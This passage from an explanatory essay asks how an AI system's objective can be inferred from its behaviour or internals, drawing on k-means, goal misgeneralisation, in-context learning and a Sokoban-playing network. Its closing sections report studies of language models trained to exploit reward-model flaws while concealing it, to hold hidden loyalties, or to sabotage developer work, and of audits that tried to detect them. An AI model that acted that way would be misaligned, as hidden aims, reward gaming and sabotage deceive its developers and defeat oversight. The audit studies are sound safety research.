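The other undetectable change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same. If an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, rewards of 10 for A and 0 for B produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0 for A and 10 for B.

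This ambiguity is harmless if the observer only wants to compute good behaviour for the same environment, but it matters once the environment changes. For example, if the action now always leads to A, it is worth 10 under one reward function and nothing under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that whenever an action's outcome probabilities change, the recovered reward may give that action any average value in the new environment. This result holds only if rewards depend on the outcome as well as the action. Watching the same agent in several environments reduces the ambiguity.

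The assumption about the planner also has to be right, and noisy rationality is badly wrong for k-means. A noisily rational program with W as its objective would return the grouping with the lowest W most often. In the nine-point example, k-means returns that grouping least often, from 6 of 36 starts. An observer who assumed noisy rationality would therefore conclude that the grouping with the lowest W was the worst of the three.

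The agent's beliefs are also unknown. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assumed that an observer can see an agent's objective and that the agent pursues it perfectly, and asked how well the observer could predict the agent's choices in a new environment. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments after learning exactly how each affects the outcome and blood pressure. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two causal models fit all the earlier observations equally well, but in one the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%, while in the other the figures are 80% and 40%. The observer can't tell which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

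Bellot and colleagues also gave an exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. The condition is easier to meet if the new situation was common in the earlier data. Their results assume a known objective. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the objective and the model of the world from behaviour, even in principle.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to apply these methods to language models. *IR³* (2026) uses inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objective that a model acquired from training on human feedback. The result is a separate reward network that people can examine, but given the ambiguities above, it is one of many that fit the behaviour. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit and using it to bound the probability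 of harmful actions in new conditions.

### Choosing tests that separate the candidates

An observer who can choose the starts and the data can still eliminate many candidates. In the nine-point example, a program that cuts at the widest gap returns the same grouping from every start, so any other grouping rules that program out. But the frequencies can mislead here too. The most common result divides the points 5 to 4, and an observer who took it for the intended one might infer that the objective is to make groups of equal size.

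A well-chosen dataset can separate two candidates in a single run. If the data are the whole numbers from 0 to 20 plus 25 and 26, the gap rule cuts between 20 and 25. K-means can't stop there, because the means would be 10 and 25.5, and 18, 19 and 20 would switch clusters. Starting with any two data points as centres, it ends with a cut between 11 and 12 or between 12 and 13.

This test does not rule out the program that cuts the sorted list in half, which would also cut between 11 and 12. The points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 43 distinguish that program from k-means, because halving the list puts 10, 11 and 43 together, while k-means always leaves 43 on its own. But the gap rule also isolates 43, so this second dataset would be useless for the original question. The observer therefore has to choose the data with particular rivals in mind.

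A failed test alone does not refute a proposed objective. A defender of the gap theory could reply that the program aims for the widest gap but is biased towards equal groups. To prevent this, the observer has to state in advance each candidate objective and how far the program may fall short of it.

### Agents trained with two possible goals

Hubinger's maze, in which a green arrow always marks the exit during training, is designed to create the same ambiguity. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a version of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small neural network to guide a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through the maze but went to the top right corner.

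In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as one way AI models can become misaligned.

In another maze, the training reward was a yellow diagonal line. Langosco and colleagues then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. Colour and shape had always gone together in training, so the training reward doesn't determine which choice is correct. Going to the gem could be an error only if the designers had intended the agent to seek the line's shape rather than its colour.

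Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs right past obstacles to reach a coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the trained agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level in training was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

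Moving the coin rules out "reach the coin" but leaves other candidates, including "move right" and "reach the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues separated these two by letting the agent pass through the wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so anyone relying on those estimates would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

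"Go to the corner" was also too simple a description of the maze agents' objective. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network from the same project, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner. One could describe this as trading off two objectives, or as pursuing one objective with lapses. Watching the agent doesn't show which description is right, though a precise version of either would make predictions that could be tested in new mazes.

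### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

A different approach starts with a candidate objective and asks how strongly the behaviour points towards it. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a system by how much better one can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues the objective, to some degree of competence, than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The score is the average gain in log probability,

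$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx 0.19 .$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. But a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its choices are just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead. That would assume that systems don't work against their own goals.

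Low scores can also come from a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove this effect by measuring

$$\frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score from random actions}}{\text{score with full use of abilities} - \text{score from random actions}} .$$

In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues asked eight language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to build towers from blocks whose heights the models could measure only imprecisely. To estimate each model's ability, they had it measure single blocks as a separate task, then simulated how well it would build towers with errors of that size. The models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one stage of a larger task, and most scored below 1. These results do not show that the models lacked goals because, as the researchers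 point out, the test covers only the goal given in the prompt, and training may also have taught the models to keep their answers short.

The random baseline has a large effect on such ratios. Over the 36 starts in the nine-point example, k-means ends with an average W of 27.28, and the minimum is 26.17. If random behaviour means choosing among all 255 ways to split the points in two, the average W is 82.4 and k-means scores 0.98 for minimising W. If it means choosing among the three groupings the observer has seen, the average is 27.22 and k-means scores −0.05.

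Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this kind that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and that each one measures only how well a formal model fits a system. They also ask how specific an observer should be about a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or any food, and a tennis player may want to win or to win by a certain margin. They are right that the score depends on the model, as the k-means figures show, but models are not all equally good, because some make false predictions. For the whole numbers from 0 to 20 plus 25 and 26, the gap rule predicts a grouping that k-means never returns, however an observer describes the program.

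More recent work tests several possible explanations of the same behaviour against each other. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text-based grids to a goal square. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected the grid, or swapped the start with the goal. This is evidence that the model was not following a simple directional rule such as "move right".

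They then added objects that looked like goals. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time.

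Arghal and colleagues say the key distracts the agent, which would be a flaw in its planning, but an observer could equally say the agent has a weak second goal of collecting keys. They note that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent sees everything relevant and pursues its goal perfectly in every new environment, and if the observer can design those environments freely. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for language models, so they combined their behavioural tests with an examination of the network's internal activity.

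## Looking for an objective inside a trained network

A researcher with full access to a neural network can read its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes from each input). The researcher can also change these numbers and run the network again. But the numbers are unlabelled, so the researcher has to work out what each group does. In a network that worked like k-means, no group would represent a score for the outcome.

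### A gradient step inside an attention layer

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt. Given a few English words with their French translations, it will translate the next word, although its weights stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples as it processes the prompt. That algorithm might have an objective separate from the training objective.

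In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that a transformer could work this way. They chose weights by hand so that one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the prompt, gives the same result as one step of gradient descent. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) describes the construction before criticising it.

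Suppose the prompt contains N examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a target $y_i$, followed by a new input x. A linear model predicts the target as Mx, for some matrix M. Its average squared error on the examples, halved for convenience, is

$$L(M) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert M x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step with learning rate η changes M by a matrix ΔM, which changes the prediction for x by

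$$\Delta M\, x = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - M x_i)\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

A linear attention layer can compute the right-hand side directly. It compares the new input with each example through the dot product $x_i \cdot x$, then uses the results as weights in a sum. The quantity that it sums is each example's current error, $y_i - M x_i$. (Ordinary attention also passes the weights through a softmax, which makes them positive and makes them add up to one.)

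With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, a starting M of 0 and η = 0.2, the dot products are 3 and 6 and the errors are 2 and 4. The weighted sum is 30, and the layer outputs 3. A gradient step would raise M from 0 to 1, which also gives a prediction of 3, and would reduce the sum of squared errors on the two examples from 20 to 5. The layer also subtracts the new predictions from the examples' targets, leaving errors of 1 and 2, so a second layer can take the next step.

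The layer doesn't square these errors or add them up, so the squared error is as implicit here as the within-cluster sum of squares, W, is in k-means. The layer also reduces its objective less reliably than k-means does, because its learning rate is fixed in the weights. If every number in the example were ten times larger, the same layer would move M from 0 to 100 instead of to the right value, 2, and the total squared error would rise from 2,000 to 4.8 million. K-means avoids this by dividing by the number of points in each cluster, which always gives a step of the right size.

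Training can produce such a layer without anyone choosing the weights. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that if a single layer of linear attention reaches the lowest possible training loss on linear regression problems, it carries out one step of gradient descent on the squared error on the examples. The training program computes a different error as its loss, the error on the new input's target. The finished layer doesn't have to compute either error.

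### Does this happen in real language models?

Shen and colleagues object that the construction shows only that suitable weights exist. The experiments supporting it trained transformers on sequences of regression problems and tested them on the same kind of problem. Language models, however, learn from ordinary text, and in-context learning appears as a by-product.

The hand-built weights also differ from those in real models. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMa-7B, an open language model from 2023, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices would have to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer entries near zero. The construction also divides by the number of examples, and Shen and colleagues ask how fixed weights could adjust to a prompt with more examples or none.

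The objection about zeros is the weaker of the two. Attention depends on the query and key matrices only through their product, so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same layer, and many of them lack the pattern of zeros. Someone who searched for the hand-built pattern could therefore miss a network that does exactly what the construction does.

The behavioural evidence against the equivalence is harder to dismiss. Gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but LLaMa-7B's outputs depend on the order. An algorithm that updates after each example, as MacQueen's version of k-means does, is also sensitive to order, so this finding alone doesn't rule out every kind of gradient descent. But Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with gradient descent on the same examples, using three measures of performance. The two agreed inconsistently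 across datasets and numbers of examples, and they changed the model's output probabilities differently. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

A later result holds for any weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, studied a transformer block, in which an attention layer passes a vector to a second layer that multiplies it by a weight matrix U. Let a be the vector that attention produces without the examples and a + δ the vector with them. Adding

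$$\Delta U = \frac{(U\delta)\, a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

to U has exactly the same effect as including the examples, because (U + ΔU)a = U(a + δ). Each further piece of the prompt changes ΔU a little, and one can write these changes as steps of gradient descent. The network never computes ΔU. It is a description of what the examples do.

Dherin and colleagues explain that any sequence of additions to a matrix is gradient descent on some loss, provided the loss may change at every step, so the result doesn't show that every transformer learns by gradient descent. For an addition G, one can choose a linear loss whose slope is −G, up to the learning rate. The result therefore holds even for a network with random weights and a prompt without any task in it. Like "rounds left to run" in k-means, such an objective fits every process and so can't be used to predict anything. The formula is informative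 only when the same loss accounts for all the steps. Dherin and colleagues recover the squared error as such a loss for linear attention with specially chosen weights. For ordinary attention, they rely on experiments with linear regression problems, in which the implicit updates closely tracked those of actual training.

### Transformers that cluster

*Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* describes a transformer that carries out Lloyd's algorithm. It has one position for each data point and one for each centre. A point's position holds its coordinates and k slots for its label. In the assignment step, each point attends to the centres, and each centre's score is minus its squared distance from the point. A very sharp softmax gives all the weight to the nearest centre, whose label goes into the point's slots. In the mean step, each centre attends equally to all the points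 with its label, which produces their mean. Other attention terms erase the old labels and centres. Each layer performs one round. In a test with 10,000 points and five clusters, ten layers matched ten rounds of Lloyd's algorithm.

The researchers also trained one layer of the same architecture, starting from random weights, to lower a smoothed version of W on many datasets, each drawn from a different mixture of Gaussians. They then applied the layer repeatedly to 320 new datasets of 512 points in 32 dimensions, with ten clusters. The average logarithm of W was about 5, compared with 5.25 for Lloyd's algorithm from the same starting centres. If the logarithm is natural, W was typically about 22% lower. The trained layer also reached a lower W than Lloyd's algorithm on datasets of 128 to 2,048 points. With k-means++ starts, the average logarithm fell to just under 5 for Lloyd's algorithm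 and about 4.85 for the trained layer.

Most of the trained layer's attention patterns resemble the hand-built ones, but it updates the centres differently. The two-part proof for k-means requires each centre to move to the mean of its points, so it doesn't apply to this layer. Someone who found labels, centres and distances in the layer might reasonably identify it as Lloyd's algorithm, but they would be wrong about the centre update, the step that matters most. W is lower at the end on average, but nobody has proved that each step lowers it or identified another quantity that each step lowers.

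Other transformers fit Gaussian mixtures. Chen, Wu and Fang (2025), in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*, trained a 12-layer network on a million batches of 64 artificial datasets, each with up to 128 points from two to five Gaussians. The training loss compared the network's estimates of the Gaussians' centres and proportions with the true values. With two Gaussians, the network and expectation-maximisation (EM) both had almost no error. With more, EM often got stuck at a local optimum and the network was more accurate.

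Chen and colleagues also proved that a transformer with 2L layers can approximate L steps of EM, so 12 layers would be enough to approximate six steps. *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had earlier given approximation bounds for both steps of EM. If the trained network did run EM, its implicit objective would be the likelihood. But Chen and colleagues proved that transformers can also carry out the central step of a spectral method, which estimates the centres from averages of products of the coordinates. The trained network's accuracy was close to that method's. The proofs establish what a transformer can do, so researchers would still have to examine the trained network's internals to find out which of these algorithms it runs, if either.

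Some networks store the cluster centres in their weights instead of their activations. Maulen-Soto, Boyer and Marion (2025), in *Attention-based clustering*, analysed a simplified attention layer with two heads, which are units that compute attention separately. Minimising a loss on unlabelled data from a Gaussian mixture moved the heads' parameters towards the true centres. Someone inspecting that trained layer could therefore find the clusters without running it on any data.

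Language models also contain information about clusters that they may not use. In *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct grouped data points listed in its prompt with 74% accuracy. The researchers then treated the attention weights between the data points as similarities and grouped the points with a standard clustering method, which was 85% accurate with the best choice of layers. Choosing the best layers inflates the second figure, but the cluster pattern was visible in most of the middle layers. It was missing from the attention related to the model's answers, so someone who examined only the middle layers would overestimate how well the model clusters.

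### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a grid of walls onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level impossible, and good play requires planning. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a search program or a model of the game's rules. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Showing it the first view of a level ten times before it moves gives it extra time to compute, which raises the share of levels it solves by 4.7%.

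*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) had already used probes to find plans in this network. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations, in this case the future moves of the boxes and the player. Taufeeque and colleagues found an easier way to read the plans. The network keeps 96 grids of activations, called channels, each with one number per square of the level. They classified 59 of these as path channels. If the "right" channel for boxes is strongly active at a square, the network will push a box right when the box reaches that square.

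To check that the network uses these channels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier moves. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They then edited activations to make the network choose a different move.

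| What the edit changed | How often the network made the new move |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next move (two groups) | 98.9% and 99.7% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Directions found by a probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Directions found by a probe for the player | 20.7% |

For boxes, the gap between channels and probe is small and the margins of error overlap. For the player, the probe's directions influenced the move much less than the channels did. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The 53.2% for the player's own channels is low partly because these channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

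The weights show how the network constructs a plan. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets, then extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, a few squares at a time. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it so that another route can replace it. If two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other and the more active one remains. The researchers tested the erasing mechanism by making the negative activations positive. In the channels that hold distant moves, the path then stayed in place in 85% of cases. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels and failed on some much larger ones because activations faded along long paths. Guided by their account of the mechanism, the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, which let the network solve a 40 × 40 level.

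It is less clear whether the network stores an evaluation of its plans. It outputs an estimate of future reward alongside each move, which Taufeeque and colleagues think probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels. Their account does not make the choice of move depend on this estimate, so the estimate resembles the inertia that scikit-learn reports after clustering. The path channels are a better candidate for a stored evaluation. Targets raise their activations, obstacles lower them, and the network picks the direction with the highest value, much as it would with a stored score for each move.

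However, this score omits the training reward's penalty of 0.1 per step. Longer paths earned less in training, but the activations don't fall as the path gets longer. The network still usually takes the shortest path because paths grow only a few squares at a time, so a short one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the rest.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation on a level with one path of 13 squares and another of 7. They started the network with both paths drawn to within two squares of completion, and it took the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it took the shorter. Path length is therefore an implicit objective of this network under normal conditions. Someone who found the stored activations and took them for the whole objective would wrongly conclude that the distance a box must be pushed doesn't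 affect the network's choice of path.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires a search guided by a stored objective. By that definition, the claim is reasonable for the competition between paths, but it doesn't cover the choice of shorter paths. Taufeeque's team found the same structures in four other networks of the same design, but studied no other architecture or game. They also can't yet explain some of the network's behaviour, such as how it decides when to switch from one box to another.

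### Audits of language models with a hidden objective

Nobody has described a large language model's workings in this much detail. Researchers have instead tested whether inspectors can find an objective that someone else has trained into one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025), one group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, and four other teams investigated it without knowing what the objective was.

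The objective concerned reward models, networks that imitate human ratings and supply the reward when developers train a language model. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on artificial documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal this.

The other five flaws served as a test. If the model had only picked up 47 habits, the training should not have made it exploit these five, but it exploited them much more often afterwards than before. It also exploited new flaws that it encountered only in news articles in its prompt. Marks and colleagues took this as evidence that the model had a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly. They define an objective by behaviour. A model has one if it acts consistently with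 pursuing it across many settings, including settings absent from training, whether or not it represents the objective internally. By this definition, the k-means loop could have W as its objective.

Three teams had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model, and failed. The successful teams all found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. Some found it with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that people can try to interpret, and others by provoking the model into revealing information.

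The success is therefore hard to credit to inspection of the network's internals. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that a simpler method, searching the training data for passages with similar meanings, would have led to the same answer. In later tests, other uses of sparse autoencoders beat this search. The task may also have been unusually easy for teams with access to the training data, because the documents stated the flaws outright. If an objective arose gradually from many ordinary training examples, there would be no such passage to find. On the other hand, the researchers had trained the model to hide its objective, which may have made the task harder than a real audit.

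Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* so that others could try their own tools. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. It replaces the human teams with an AI agent and measures how much each tool improves the agent's success. Tools that produced accurate guesses about a model's behaviour didn't always help, because the agent often failed to use those guesses well. A tool's accuracy when tested alone may therefore overstate its value in an audit.

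Anthropic has also tested its pre-release model audit. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97% confident that each of the three saboteurs was a saboteur.

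Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but the evidence disappeared when it summarised and averaged over thousands of them. Treutlein and colleagues point out that all five models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which hid the difference. The audit relied on behaviour and the models' written reasoning, so it shows that auditors can detect a harmful aim without locating it in the weights, at least when the model makes no effort to conceal it.

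### What would count as evidence

An inspector who searches a network for a stored objective and finds none has learned little about whether the network optimises something. The same search would find none in the k-means loop or in the attention layer that performs gradient descent. Another, more ordinary explanation for a failed search is that the objective is there in a form her tools can't detect.

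A researcher looking for an implicit objective would have to start from the network's steps. In the clustering transformer, she would read off the labels and centres after each layer and look for a quantity that improves from one layer to the next. As with k-means, she should then test this candidate objective on new data and, if possible, derive it from the weights.

Finding a quantity inside a network doesn't prove that the network uses it, just as finding the inertia function in scikit-learn doesn't prove that inertia guides the clustering. The Sokoban probe for the player's moves and the clusters in Llama's attention are similar cases. A probe is especially easy to misread because it is itself trained, so it can compute a quantity from activations that the network never combines.

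Changing a component and observing the result gives stronger evidence, as when replacing the mean with the median changes the objective that k-means minimises. In the Sokoban network, editing a path channel redirects a box. The change in behaviour should match a prediction, because damage to almost any part of a network makes it perform worse. General damage would not easily explain why 86% of the edits to one kind of channel produce the move the inspector chose.

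Redirecting a box with an edit proves that the network follows its plan, but the plan is a means, and the edit doesn't show why the network selects one plan over another. To find that out, the inspector has to change the conditions under which plans compete, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the two partly drawn paths. An edit that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the Sokoban network has several channels for each direction and others might make up for the loss of one.

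### Whether capable planners need a stored objective

A defender of Hubinger and colleagues' definition can reply that k-means and the Sokoban network each do one narrow job. K-means can do without a score because Lloyd worked out in advance which steps would lower W. Training can likewise find suitable steps for a network whose task never changes. A system that takes on new goals every day can't have suitable steps ready for each one, so it would need to hold some description of the current goal and use it to choose actions. Using an explicit objective also has practical advantages, as the results of Hartigan's method and D-LO show.

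This is a strong argument, and the trained networks partly support it. The model that Marks and colleagues built could exploit a flaw it had just read about in a news article, so it must have carried information about that flaw while composing its answer. The Sokoban network has channels for the positions of the targets, which differ from level to level. But a network can represent a goal without computing a score for it. The Sokoban network extends paths from the target squares without adding up the value of a whole plan. Better performance doesn't always require comparing whole outcomes either, since the trained clustering transformer reached a lower W than Lloyd's algorithm while keeping only one set of labels and centres at a time.

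In these examples, the networks store what varies between tasks, and the steps of their computation contain what stays the same. The Sokoban targets are in different places in each level, so the network records where they are, but the penalty for each step is always the same and affects only how the paths grow. In the attention layer, the examples change with each prompt, but the squared-error objective stays the same. A few small networks can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern holds in larger systems, someone who finds a model's current goal may still miss preferences that training rewarded in every task, such as a preference for whatever pleases its evaluators. To find those preferences, they would have to vary conditions that never varied in training.
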